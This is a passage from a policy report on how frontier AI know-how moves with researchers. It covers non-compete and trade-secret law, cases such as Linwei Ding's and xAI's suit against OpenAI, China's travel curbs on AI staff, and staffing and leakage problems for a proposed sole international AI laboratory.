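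New researchers also need practice to develop judgement. Weapons designers developed theirs through years of routine work beside people who had seen many tests. SignalFire reports that twelve large technology companies now hire about 65 per cent fewer new graduates than in 2019, and that AI has automated many of the tasks beginners used to learn on. Most of these companies are not frontier laboratories, and some of the fall comes from the end of a hiring boom. But if frontier companies also hire fewer graduates, fewer people will get the practice that teaches them which experiments to run, and each experienced researcher who leaves will take a larger share of the company's judgement.

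## Legal limits on the movement of AI researchers

A company cannot recover the knowledge an experienced researcher takes to a rival, so it may try to prevent the move, usually with a non-compete clause. Enforcing the clause does not require working out which parts of the researcher's knowledge are secrets and which are ordinary skill, because it bars the researcher from working for the rival at all.

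### Non-compete clauses

Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, which has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exception is for people who sell a business. Since the start of 2024, non-competes signed in other states have also been void in California. OpenAI could not have used a non-compete against the employees who left to found Anthropic.

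The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, tried to extend something like California's rule to the whole country. In April 2024 it issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes, which it estimated bound 30 million workers. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, two weeks before it would have taken effect, ruling that Congress had not given the agency the power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the question to the states.

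Britain allows non-competes that go no further than reasonably needed to protect the employer's business. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that London-based Google DeepMind had used them to keep some of its AI staff from joining competitors for six months or a year, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their contracts.

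Buck and Epoch AI estimate that outsiders are only a few months behind, so six months is a long time to keep a secret in this field. A researcher who waits a year may find that much of what DeepMind wanted to protect is already public. Skill at running large training projects would become outdated more slowly, much as Zippe's centrifuge skills remained useful after the Soviet cooling-off period.

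Ronald Gilson, an American law professor, argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley succeed. The sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian had already compared it with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, and credited its greater success to a culture in which engineers changed jobs and shared what they knew. Gilson thought that the culture depended on the law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so an engineer who left a Boston firm often had to go to another industry or region, while an engineer in California could join a nearby competitor.

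Each employer would prefer to keep its own staff and still hire from its rivals, so companies would not have agreed to free movement. California's law forced it on all of them, and a firm could make up for what it lost when people left by hiring from other firms. Gilson called this result a historical accident rather than something the state's lawmakers planned in 1872. If his account is right, a government that wanted to stop AI knowledge from spreading between companies would prefer the old Massachusetts rule, but would have to accept slower progress.

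A comparison of two districts cannot isolate the effect of the law, because Silicon Valley also had Stanford University, a great deal of military funding and more venture capital. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that computer workers changed employers unusually often in Silicon Valley, but also in computer clusters elsewhere in California. Gilson's account explains this pattern better than the general appeal of Silicon Valley does. However, Californians in other industries did not change employers more often than people in other states, so the law alone cannot be enough to increase mobility.

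Michigan provides a cleaner test. It barred non-competes from 1905 until 1985, when a new competition law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors between employers, and compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce the clauses. They estimated that the change cut inventors' mobility by about 8 per cent, and by about twice as much for inventors whose skills were specific to their employer or to a narrow field. An earlier draft put the overall effect at 34 per cent, so its size is less certain than its direction.

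An 8 per cent cut would make little difference at a frontier company. OpenAI would lose about 18 people a year for every 100 it employs, instead of about 20. But the Michigan figure averages everyone, including inventors who had never signed a clause and those whose employers would not have gone to court. The effect is probably much larger for someone who has signed and whose employer is willing to go to court. Patent records also show a move only when the inventor patents something for the new employer.

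Marx and Fleming, with Jasjit Singh, later found that enforcing non-competes also encouraged inventors to leave the state. After 1985, Michigan's inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce the clauses, and this was especially true of inventors whose work was most influential.

### Copied files and remembered skill

In California, employers have to rely mainly on trade secret law, which restricts the use of information but leaves people free to change jobs. Tishler (2025), in *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, explains that a company suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act must prove that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that somebody acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. The Act lets a judge act against a threatened leak, but not forbid someone to take a job. Any conditions on the job must rest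 on evidence of a threatened leak and not "merely on the information the person knows".

In principle, information that an employee has only memorized can be a trade secret. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that an insurance agent may not use a confidential client list from memory any more than from a copy. A federal appeals court went further in 1995, when it upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at a rival, Quaker, for about five months because he could hardly do the new job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans. California's courts have rejected this doctrine of "inevitable disclosure" because they regard it as imposing a non-compete agreement that the employee never signed.

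Courts also let employees keep using their general skill and experience. A researcher who tells a new employer the exact data mixture that worked best at the old one could be disclosing a trade secret. But if the researcher warns that a proposed experiment will probably fail, that advice would be hard to trace to a particular secret, as would a weapons designer's choice between two parts.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that a case is much stronger when there are copied files as evidence. Ding worked on the software for Google's AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began uploading confidential material to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The material covered Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine, and a custom networking component. He downloaded it to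 his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the former Google engineer took more than 500 files, while the later indictment alleged more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that he took about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents and that nobody had shown he made any money from them.

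In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage verdict was the first in the United States to involve AI, but Judge Vince Chhabria threw it out in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government while he was copying the files. Ding applied to a Chinese state talent programme only later. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

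While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In November 2023 he circulated a document that claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did have that experience, and he would have taken it to China even if he had copied nothing. If he had resigned without taking any files and built a similar system from what he had learned, prosecutors would have had no upload records to use as evidence and probably could not have brought a case.

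After Ding's conviction, the State Department imposed sanctions in October 2026 on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His sentence was lighter than that of Anthony Levandowski, who took files about self-driving cars from Google before starting his own company. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months in 2020 after pleading guilty to stealing one of the files, and received a presidential pardon the following January.

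It is much harder to hold the hiring company liable than the departing employee. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI for trade secret theft. It alleged that eight former employees had taken source code for its chatbot Grok and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. An amended complaint that Tishler analysed listed Grok's training methods, the cabling and cooling of xAI's data centres, its suppliers' prices and its research plans.

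In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI but let xAI try again. She wrote that the complaint contained no facts suggesting that OpenAI induced the theft, or that the former employees used any stolen secrets once they worked there. xAI then concentrated on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. On 15 June the judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that his presentation disclosed any. She dismissed the case for good, calling a further attempt "futile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

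According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*, the judge reasoned that asking a candidate about past work does not amount to asking for secrets. This protects ordinary job interviews, in which every candidate has to talk about what they have done, but it also protects a channel through which much unpublished knowledge probably moves between AI companies.

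xAI has a separate suit against Li himself, which the June ruling did not decide. The company accuses him of copying confidential files, and he denies wrongdoing. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor. The order kept an engineer out of his field in California, where a non-compete could not have done so, but xAI had to come to court with evidence of copying to get it.

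Copied files give a court something definite to examine and make it possible to punish the person who took them, but they do not guarantee that a company will win, since xAI alleged copying in both suits. A rival that never asks for or receives files faces little legal risk, whatever its new employees remember.

### Agreements about what leavers may say

Companies also ask departing staff to sign agreements restricting what they can say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

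OpenAI reversed the policy within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he had not known about the term. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. On 23 May the company began telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise OpenAI.

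An agreement of this kind does not keep skill inside a company, since a departing employee who had signed one could still join a rival the next day. It can, however, suppress information about the company's conduct, which regulators and the public may need more than a competitor does. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which bars developers of frontier models from using contracts to prevent certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law left the duty to keep technical secrets in force.

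The episode shows how much influence equity gives an employer. By threatening employees' savings, a company can get them to make promises that few people would otherwise make. California would not let a company use this threat to enforce a non-compete, but a company anywhere may promise more equity to those who stay.

### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government places the strictest limits on AI researchers, restricting their movement across borders as well as between employers. Information about these limits comes partly from published rules and partly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

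The anonymous reports describe a system that has tightened in stages. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden it. *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that officials feared travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that the United States might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek had asked some staff to hand in their passports.

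In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI staff at private Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before any trip abroad. China had long placed this restriction on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state firms. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Bloomberg report as carried by The Straits Times, officials now chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list.

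On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. Its sources did not know whether the rule covered every executive's family, but said that the authorities planned to extend it to more people. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that as far as he knew this was the first time the limits had been extended to relatives. HK01 says that the families of nuclear scientists and other restricted staff had already faced similar limits, so restricting relatives may be new only for private companies.

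Dozens of outlets have repeated these accounts, but most rely on the same Bloomberg reporting, so they add little evidence. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg. The best-documented case concerns Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. After Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of its founders from leaving China during a review of the sale. The Chinese government blocked the deal in April 2026.

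The published law is narrower than these reports suggest. An order from China's cabinet, in force since 15 September (State Council, 2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has broken the rules on exporting technology in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The order sets no limit on the length of these bans, although it sets a ban of six months to three years for some other offences, such as getting travel documents by fraud. Officials must tell the person in writing why they have imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

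Lawyers at the firm Han Kun stress in Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) that an exit ban requires a violation, and that officials may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. They add that the order creates no general system of exit permits, and that an older law already allowed exit bans. If the anonymous reports are correct, people who have broken no rule need permission to travel because their work is important. That would go beyond the new order's power over technology offences, though the government might claim an older or unpublished legal basis.

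Dai Menghao, a trade lawyer at King & Wood, told the *Financial Times* that the words "may endanger" in the order leave officials considerable discretion, according to Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks*. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that national security now has such a broad meaning that people could easily face bans without the promised protections. China's internet regulator responded that the rules target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. The government had published no guidance on how to apply the technology clause when the National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* analysed it.

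China defines violations of its technology export rules broadly. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's Export Control Law, *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020), covers technical data that a Chinese citizen supplies to a foreign person, much as the American rule on deemed exports does. The State Council's regulations on technology trade, *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), count technical services as a form of transfer. An engineer could therefore break the rules by advising a foreign company, even without sending it any files.

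On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding AI to the technologies these rules control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the draft, which would add 40 items to the list and ban the export of 14 of them. For the most capable models, companies would need a licence to export the weights, the source code and the methods used to improve training. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's top ten on one of several measures. By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold and four had reached the parameter threshold.

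The ministry is taking comments for a month, so the list may change, but companies already have to register such exports when they sell or license a technology abroad or when a foreign owner takes control of it. That would cover a sale like Manus's. The draft does not mention employees who take jobs abroad, but a researcher who explained a controlled training method to a new employer could be exporting it without a licence, and could then face an exit ban on the next visit home.

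Travel limits can curb the spread of tacit knowledge in a way trade secret law cannot, because an engineer who never leaves China can't work beside a foreign team for a year. They do much less to contain explicit knowledge, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models and the draft does not cover technology that is already public.

### Rules for Americans and for chip engineers

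American export law mostly controls the transfer of technology, not the movement of people. The main exception dates from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence from any "US person" who helps certain Chinese factories develop or produce advanced chips. The term includes permanent residents, and the rule applies even if the person uses no American technology and reveals no secret. In this respect it resembles Part 810, the American rule on help for foreign nuclear programmes.

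ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, responded quickly to the rule by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies. Some left their jobs, but the rule also gave people a reason to change citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, and the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. No equivalent rule covers Americans who work on AI models for a Chinese company.

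South Korea relies more on contracts. Under a 2022 law, companies that hold "national strategic" technologies may designate key engineers, sign agreements with them that limit work for foreign rivals, and ask the government for records of their travel. Ordinary non-competes can also bind these engineers, although enforcement is slow. A memory chip researcher left SK hynix in July 2022 after promising not to join a competitor for two years, and then went to the American company Micron. A court in Seoul ordered him to stop working there in early 2024, when about five months of the two years remained, and set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed.

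Taiwan's rules are the closest to China's, but its legislature has published their limits. Since amendments in 2022, people who work on key national technologies with substantial government funding have needed approval to visit mainland China, both during the work and for three years after they leave it. Anyone who passes a key national technology to China can go to prison for up to twelve years. The approval rule does not cover engineers at private firms without that funding, or jobs in the United States or Japan.

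### What the limits cost

Limits on leaving can make a country's researchers leave sooner. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad before their work becomes important enough to restrict their travel. Inventors similarly left Michigan when the state began to enforce non-competes. A student who emigrates at 22 takes less knowledge than an expert of 35 but may spend a whole career abroad.

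The limits also discourage people from returning to China. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society's news service that China had done a "very good job" of bringing AI talent home, but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". Someone who has worked at an American company might hesitate to return to a country they could not easily leave again. Chinese companies would then lose the experience those people gained abroad, which is hard to acquire otherwise.

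Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks that China's limits on travel by skilled workers will hurt the country more than its limits on moving money. She was discussing Chinese companies' overseas operations, which depend on engineers who may now be unable to travel or may refuse a foreign posting. Consultants in Shanghai told the *Financial Times* that they had become cautious about helping technical staff at leading companies, and their families, apply for residence abroad. The rules may therefore also discourage travel that they allow.

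Nobody has measured these effects, and there are reasons to expect them to be small at first. China has many AI researchers, good jobs for them and growing companies. The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who stayed to work in China had already risen from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025, before the approval system reached private companies, so a further rise would not prove that the curbs work. Family ties also keep people at home. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted.

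Travel limits that keep a Chinese researcher from attending a conference in Vancouver prevent them from learning there as well as from revealing what they know. Chinese AI has gained a lot from researchers who studied or worked abroad. If the United States keeps its lead mainly through compute, as Mertens and colleagues' results suggest, it loses less from these limits than Chinese companies do.

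These limits also burden the researchers themselves. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it has only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States, Britain and South Korea are parties, and Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, has written the covenant into its own law.

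In 1999 the UN committee that monitors the covenant said that restrictions under the exception must be proportionate, and that the laws behind them must not give officials unlimited discretion. One of the committee's examples of an unacceptable restriction was preventing someone from leaving a country merely because they hold "State secrets". The Soviet Union had for years given that reason for refusing to let Jewish scientists and engineers emigrate.

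By this standard, a permanent travel ban on everyone who knows how to train a frontier model would be very hard to justify. A short waiting period on full pay, which the employee accepted in advance and a court can review, interferes with the right much less because it limits where people may work, not whether they may leave. The reported Chinese approval system interferes far more. People are put on the list without applying, no published rule explains how to get off it, and spouses and children who hold no secrets also need permission.

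## Hiring and departures at a sole AI laboratory

Someone who leaves OpenAI today can go to work for Anthropic. If an international agreement allowed only one laboratory to build advanced AI, people who left it would have no lawful rival to join. They could still work for a government that had stayed out of the agreement, join a secret project, or work on whatever AI the agreement allowed. Several groups have proposed such a laboratory, or a ban that might lead to one. Their proposals go into much more detail about chips and model weights than about how the laboratory would hire people or what those people could do after leaving.

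### What the proposals say about staff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a treaty that would make MAGIC the only laboratory allowed to train AI models above a set amount of compute. They expect it to attract the best researchers because nobody else could offer the same resources or problems. Staff would go through strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each would see only part of the research. They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they left.

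Hausenloy and his co-authors do not say how long the non-compete would last, whether the laboratory would pay people during that time, or whose courts would enforce it. California voids such clauses, and an international laboratory could not itself jail people who broke its rules. They also do not discuss the researchers MAGIC turned away, or whether its staff could tell outsiders about a danger. They acknowledge that an international staff would make security harder, and propose that many countries join the ban on outside development while few take part in the most advanced research.

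The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposes a halt instead of a sole laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The halt could last for decades, and one possible condition for ending it is a globally monitored development project.

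The MIRI draft would also require governments to stop research on better general training methods, on ways to train models outside monitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach this research, or let anyone under their jurisdiction do it. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations, such as former AI companies.

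Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only some hundreds of the technical staff at the top AI companies are, in their view, critical. They estimate the total technical staff at about 5,000, based on 2,708 names on the author lists of six models and an allowance for companies such as Anthropic that publish no such list. For the smaller figure they cite David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who put the number of people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget at "sub-150".

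Their treaty would put many of the 5,000 out of work. They mention two precedents for paying experts to stay within the rules, the Moscow science centre that supported former Soviet weapons scientists and the American programme that employed German rocket engineers after the war. But they do not design a scheme for AI researchers or estimate its cost.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes a coalition in which the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. The coalition would contract the work to one or more existing companies, and members would need its permission to train models above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The paper treats recruitment mainly as a reason for the United States to share control. Foreign researchers might not want to help one country dominate, and the best American researchers might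 be more willing to accept burdensome security for an international project. Other countries could also threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects.

Forethought's proposal has no rules for people who leave. Staff would presumably work for the contractor, under its ordinary contracts and local law. An engineer at a Californian contractor could then resign and join a company that trains models just below the limit.

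### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

The idea of recruiting scientists by giving one institution the most interesting work is older than AI. Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The United States presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

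The consultants first studied inspection, but rejected it as the main safeguard partly because of the staff it would need. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to check where scientists and technologists worked, and probably students too, which the consultants thought Americans would find as obnoxious as anyone else would. They expected the job to put off able people and attract the kind of man who had joined Prohibition squads. Such inspectors would not recognise a new method of making bomb material.

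*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Authority that would do research and development as well as policing. Scientists would join a growing field "on the ground floor", and the same people could inspect a foreign reactor while advising its operators. The report's chapter on organisation, reproduced by Atomic Archive, names personnel as one of the key problems. The Authority would recruit internationally and give much weight to nationality, but the chapter has no rules for people who leave.

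Hausenloy and colleagues would attract people in much the same way as the 1946 consultants but treat their knowledge quite differently. The consultants wanted the Authority's scientists to associate freely with outsiders and exchange staff with national laboratories, and they thought it unwise to exclude outside experts even from the dangerous work. Once their plan was in full operation, they wrote, there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy".

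The consultants could accept this openness because they relied on controlling uranium. Mining it without the Authority would be illegal for any purpose, so a physicist who left with all he knew would have no lawful material to use. They recognised that the knowledge had some value, and Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. But the consultants expected American security to depend less and less on other people's ignorance.

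### Counting the people outside

When a sole AI laboratory opened, thousands of people would already be able to build the technology it was meant to control. Those it did not hire would still know how to train the best models of that day. Its recruits would learn newer methods that nobody outside had seen, and some would later leave with that knowledge. Many of those who left would probably join firms doing permitted AI work, where they would stay in practice and teach their colleagues, and the laboratory would hire some of their replacements from the same firms.

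An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the laboratory keeps 2,000 researchers, 10 per cent of them leave and are replaced each year, and a leaver's knowledge stays current for two years. The number of people outside with current knowledge settles at

2,000 × 0.10 × 2 = 400.

Now suppose that leavers accept a year's pay in return for staying out of rival work. Half of the 400 are in that year at any time, which leaves

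2,000 × 0.10 × (2 − 1) = 200

people free to use what they know.

Suppose also that 3,000 researchers never got a job at the laboratory, so that the two groups add up to the 5,000 that Scher and colleagues estimate. These 3,000 see none of the laboratory's work, but their knowledge stays current for two years, and they have signed no agreement restricting its use. On opening day, 3,000 people outside the laboratory are therefore free to use current knowledge. By the end of the first year, 200 people have left the laboratory, but all of them are still in their waiting period. After two years the knowledge of the 3,000 is out of date, and only 200 leavers are free to use current knowledge, a fifteenth of the number on opening day.

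A waiting period for leavers would not affect the largest group at the most dangerous time. Paying all 3,000 people not to do rival work for a year would cost as much as fifteen years of payments to leavers. Hiring everyone would avoid the problem at the start, but more people would leave later.

| Change to the example | Outside with current knowledge, after the early years | Free to use it |
|---|---|---|
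| None | 400 | 200 |
| 5% leave each year | 200 | 100 |
| 20% leave each year | 800 | 400 |
| Knowledge stays current for one year | 200 | 0 |
| Knowledge stays current for five years | 1,000 | 800 |
| No waiting period | 400 | 400 |
| Two-year waiting period | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 researchers, with 4,000 never hired | 200 | 100 |
| 5,000 researchers, with nobody left out | 1,000 | 500 |

The leaving rate is the easiest assumption to check. The career data for Anthropic and OpenAI imply that very roughly 10 to 20 per cent of people leave each year. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites figures from the recruitment company Randstad, in which 33 per cent of workers with AI skills and one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year. That group is much broader than frontier researchers. A sole laboratory might lose fewer people than today's companies because no rival could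 offer them the same work, or it might lose more because of its security rules.

How long knowledge stays current matters more, and it depends on the ban itself. Today secrets go out of date quickly because competitors are only months behind. If the ban worked, outsiders would stop catching up, and a former employee's knowledge might stay valuable for five years. The waiting period would then cover only a fifth of the former staff whose knowledge was still current.

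The example also counts everyone equally. If only 150 people were critical and the laboratory hired them all, the same assumptions would leave 30 outside with current knowledge, 15 of them free to use it. These 15 could matter more than the other 185. People also do not always leave at a steady rate. A serious dispute over safety might lead 200 people to resign at once, and their waiting periods would end together.

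### What each limit would do

A sole laboratory could try to reduce these numbers in several ways, most of which would also affect who would take a job there and whether staff could resign and speak out.

| Limit | Leakage | Recruitment | Resigning and warning the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contracts | Lower, if people renew | Put off people unsure about the work | Make resigning expensive |
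| Paid waiting period | Half as many free in the example | Small cost if on full pay | Little effect, unless the pay depends on silence |
| Lifelong secrecy duty | Protects methods people can state, but not judgement | Moderate cost | Severe, unless the law protects warnings |
| Dividing knowledge among teams | Each leaver knows less | Puts off people who want to see the whole project | Fewer people know enough to warn |
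| National quotas | Spread knowledge to more countries | Exclude some of the best people but win support from governments | Make it harder for one government to silence everybody |
| Secondment | Guarantees departures | Attracts people who want to keep their old jobs | The home employer can punish them |
| Travel approval | Hinders teaching abroad, but not phone calls | Strong deterrent, above all to foreigners | Can trap someone who needs to leave in order to speak |

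Long contracts are of limited use in retaining staff. At a laboratory that loses 10 per cent of its staff a year, people stay for ten years on average. If everybody signed for five years and nobody renewed, 20 per cent would leave every year. The laboratory could hold back some pay until the end of a long contract, but it could then put the same pressure on departing staff that OpenAI did through their equity.

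The paid waiting period is the least harmful limit. If full pay averaged $1 million a year (also an invented figure), it would cost the example laboratory $200 million a year. But with only one laboratory, it is unclear what the waiting period would forbid. Most rival work would already be a crime, and a contract would hardly stop someone willing to join a secret project. The waiting period would mainly affect people returning to permitted work and people going to countries outside the agreement, which might not enforce it.

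A lifelong secrecy duty would protect particular methods better than it would protect judgement, as it does for nuclear weapons. Its main drawback would be weaker public oversight. When several companies build advanced AI, people at one can often tell whether another's safety claims are plausible. With a sole laboratory, only its staff and recent leavers could judge its latest systems, and the duty would restrict the 400 people best able to do so, since they are also the people who could leak its methods.

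Scher and colleagues' draft treaty voids any secrecy agreement that would stop someone from reporting a breach of the treaty or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It forbids retaliation, including restrictions on movement, and offers asylum to people who report and to their families. But it protects only reports to governments and the treaty's bodies, so a researcher who thought those bodies were ignoring a danger would have no protection if they went to the press or the public.

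Dividing knowledge among teams is the only limit that reduces how much a departing employee knows. But whoever combines the teams' improvements into one model sees most of them, and researchers who see only one part may not realise that the whole is dangerous.

Quotas and secondment would serve political ends. The consultants of 1946 wanted governments to stay well informed about the Authority, partly through the mix of nationalities on its staff. If a laboratory is trying to keep its methods secret, informing governments this way is leakage. If 500 of the 2,000 researchers in the example came on three-year loans, about 167 of them would go home each year, and 150 of the others would leave. The number of people outside the laboratory with current knowledge would rise from 400 to more than 600. A government that had lent researchers would want them back at work, so it would have little reason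 to enforce a waiting period. Secondment is also the kind of training abroad that Carrigan warned about.

Travel approval raises the same objections as China's exit controls, and people might accept it more readily if they agreed to it when they took the job. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the wider restrictions that staff might face in a public-private project led by the United States. Vetting can cover finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad, and may work in sealed rooms without their phones or the usual office software. The paper concludes that such rules would probably severely harm recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

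Poor retention would partly defeat the purpose of the rules. If strict security doubled the leaving rate to 20 per cent, 400 people would be free to use current knowledge even with a one-year waiting period, as many as in a more relaxed laboratory with no waiting period.

Some security is still necessary, because one insider can copy in minutes what took years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends giving fewer people access to sensitive systems, and suggests checking researchers for links to foreign intelligence without giving them a full security clearance. Measures like these protect files and burden staff much less than rules that restrict them after they leave.

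### Whether controlling chips is enough

The best argument against strict limits on staff is that a leaver cannot train a frontier model without thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. If the treaty's inspectors knew where all the large clusters were, a secret project could hire all 200 free leavers and still be unable to train a frontier model. The laboratory could then spare its staff most of the restrictions and have a better chance of hiring the people it wanted.

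*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain in language models' efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The other was the adoption of the Chinchilla scaling laws. The benefit from both depends on the amount of compute, so much of what looks like steady progress in methods may come from using more compute. The estimate relies on extrapolation, but if it is right, many methods that a departing employee learned on a huge cluster would be much less useful on a small one.

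*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme form of the same idea, in which better methods make AI more capable only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving too, however good the methods became.

Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold every year, which would mean a hundredfold drop in a little over four years. A model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, the most their treaty would ever allow, would then take 10<sup>22</sup>, which would need no approval.

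*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets owners keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speed given in the draft, they would need two years at full speed to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup>. Real training runs are slower, but a month would probably be enough for 10<sup>22</sup>.

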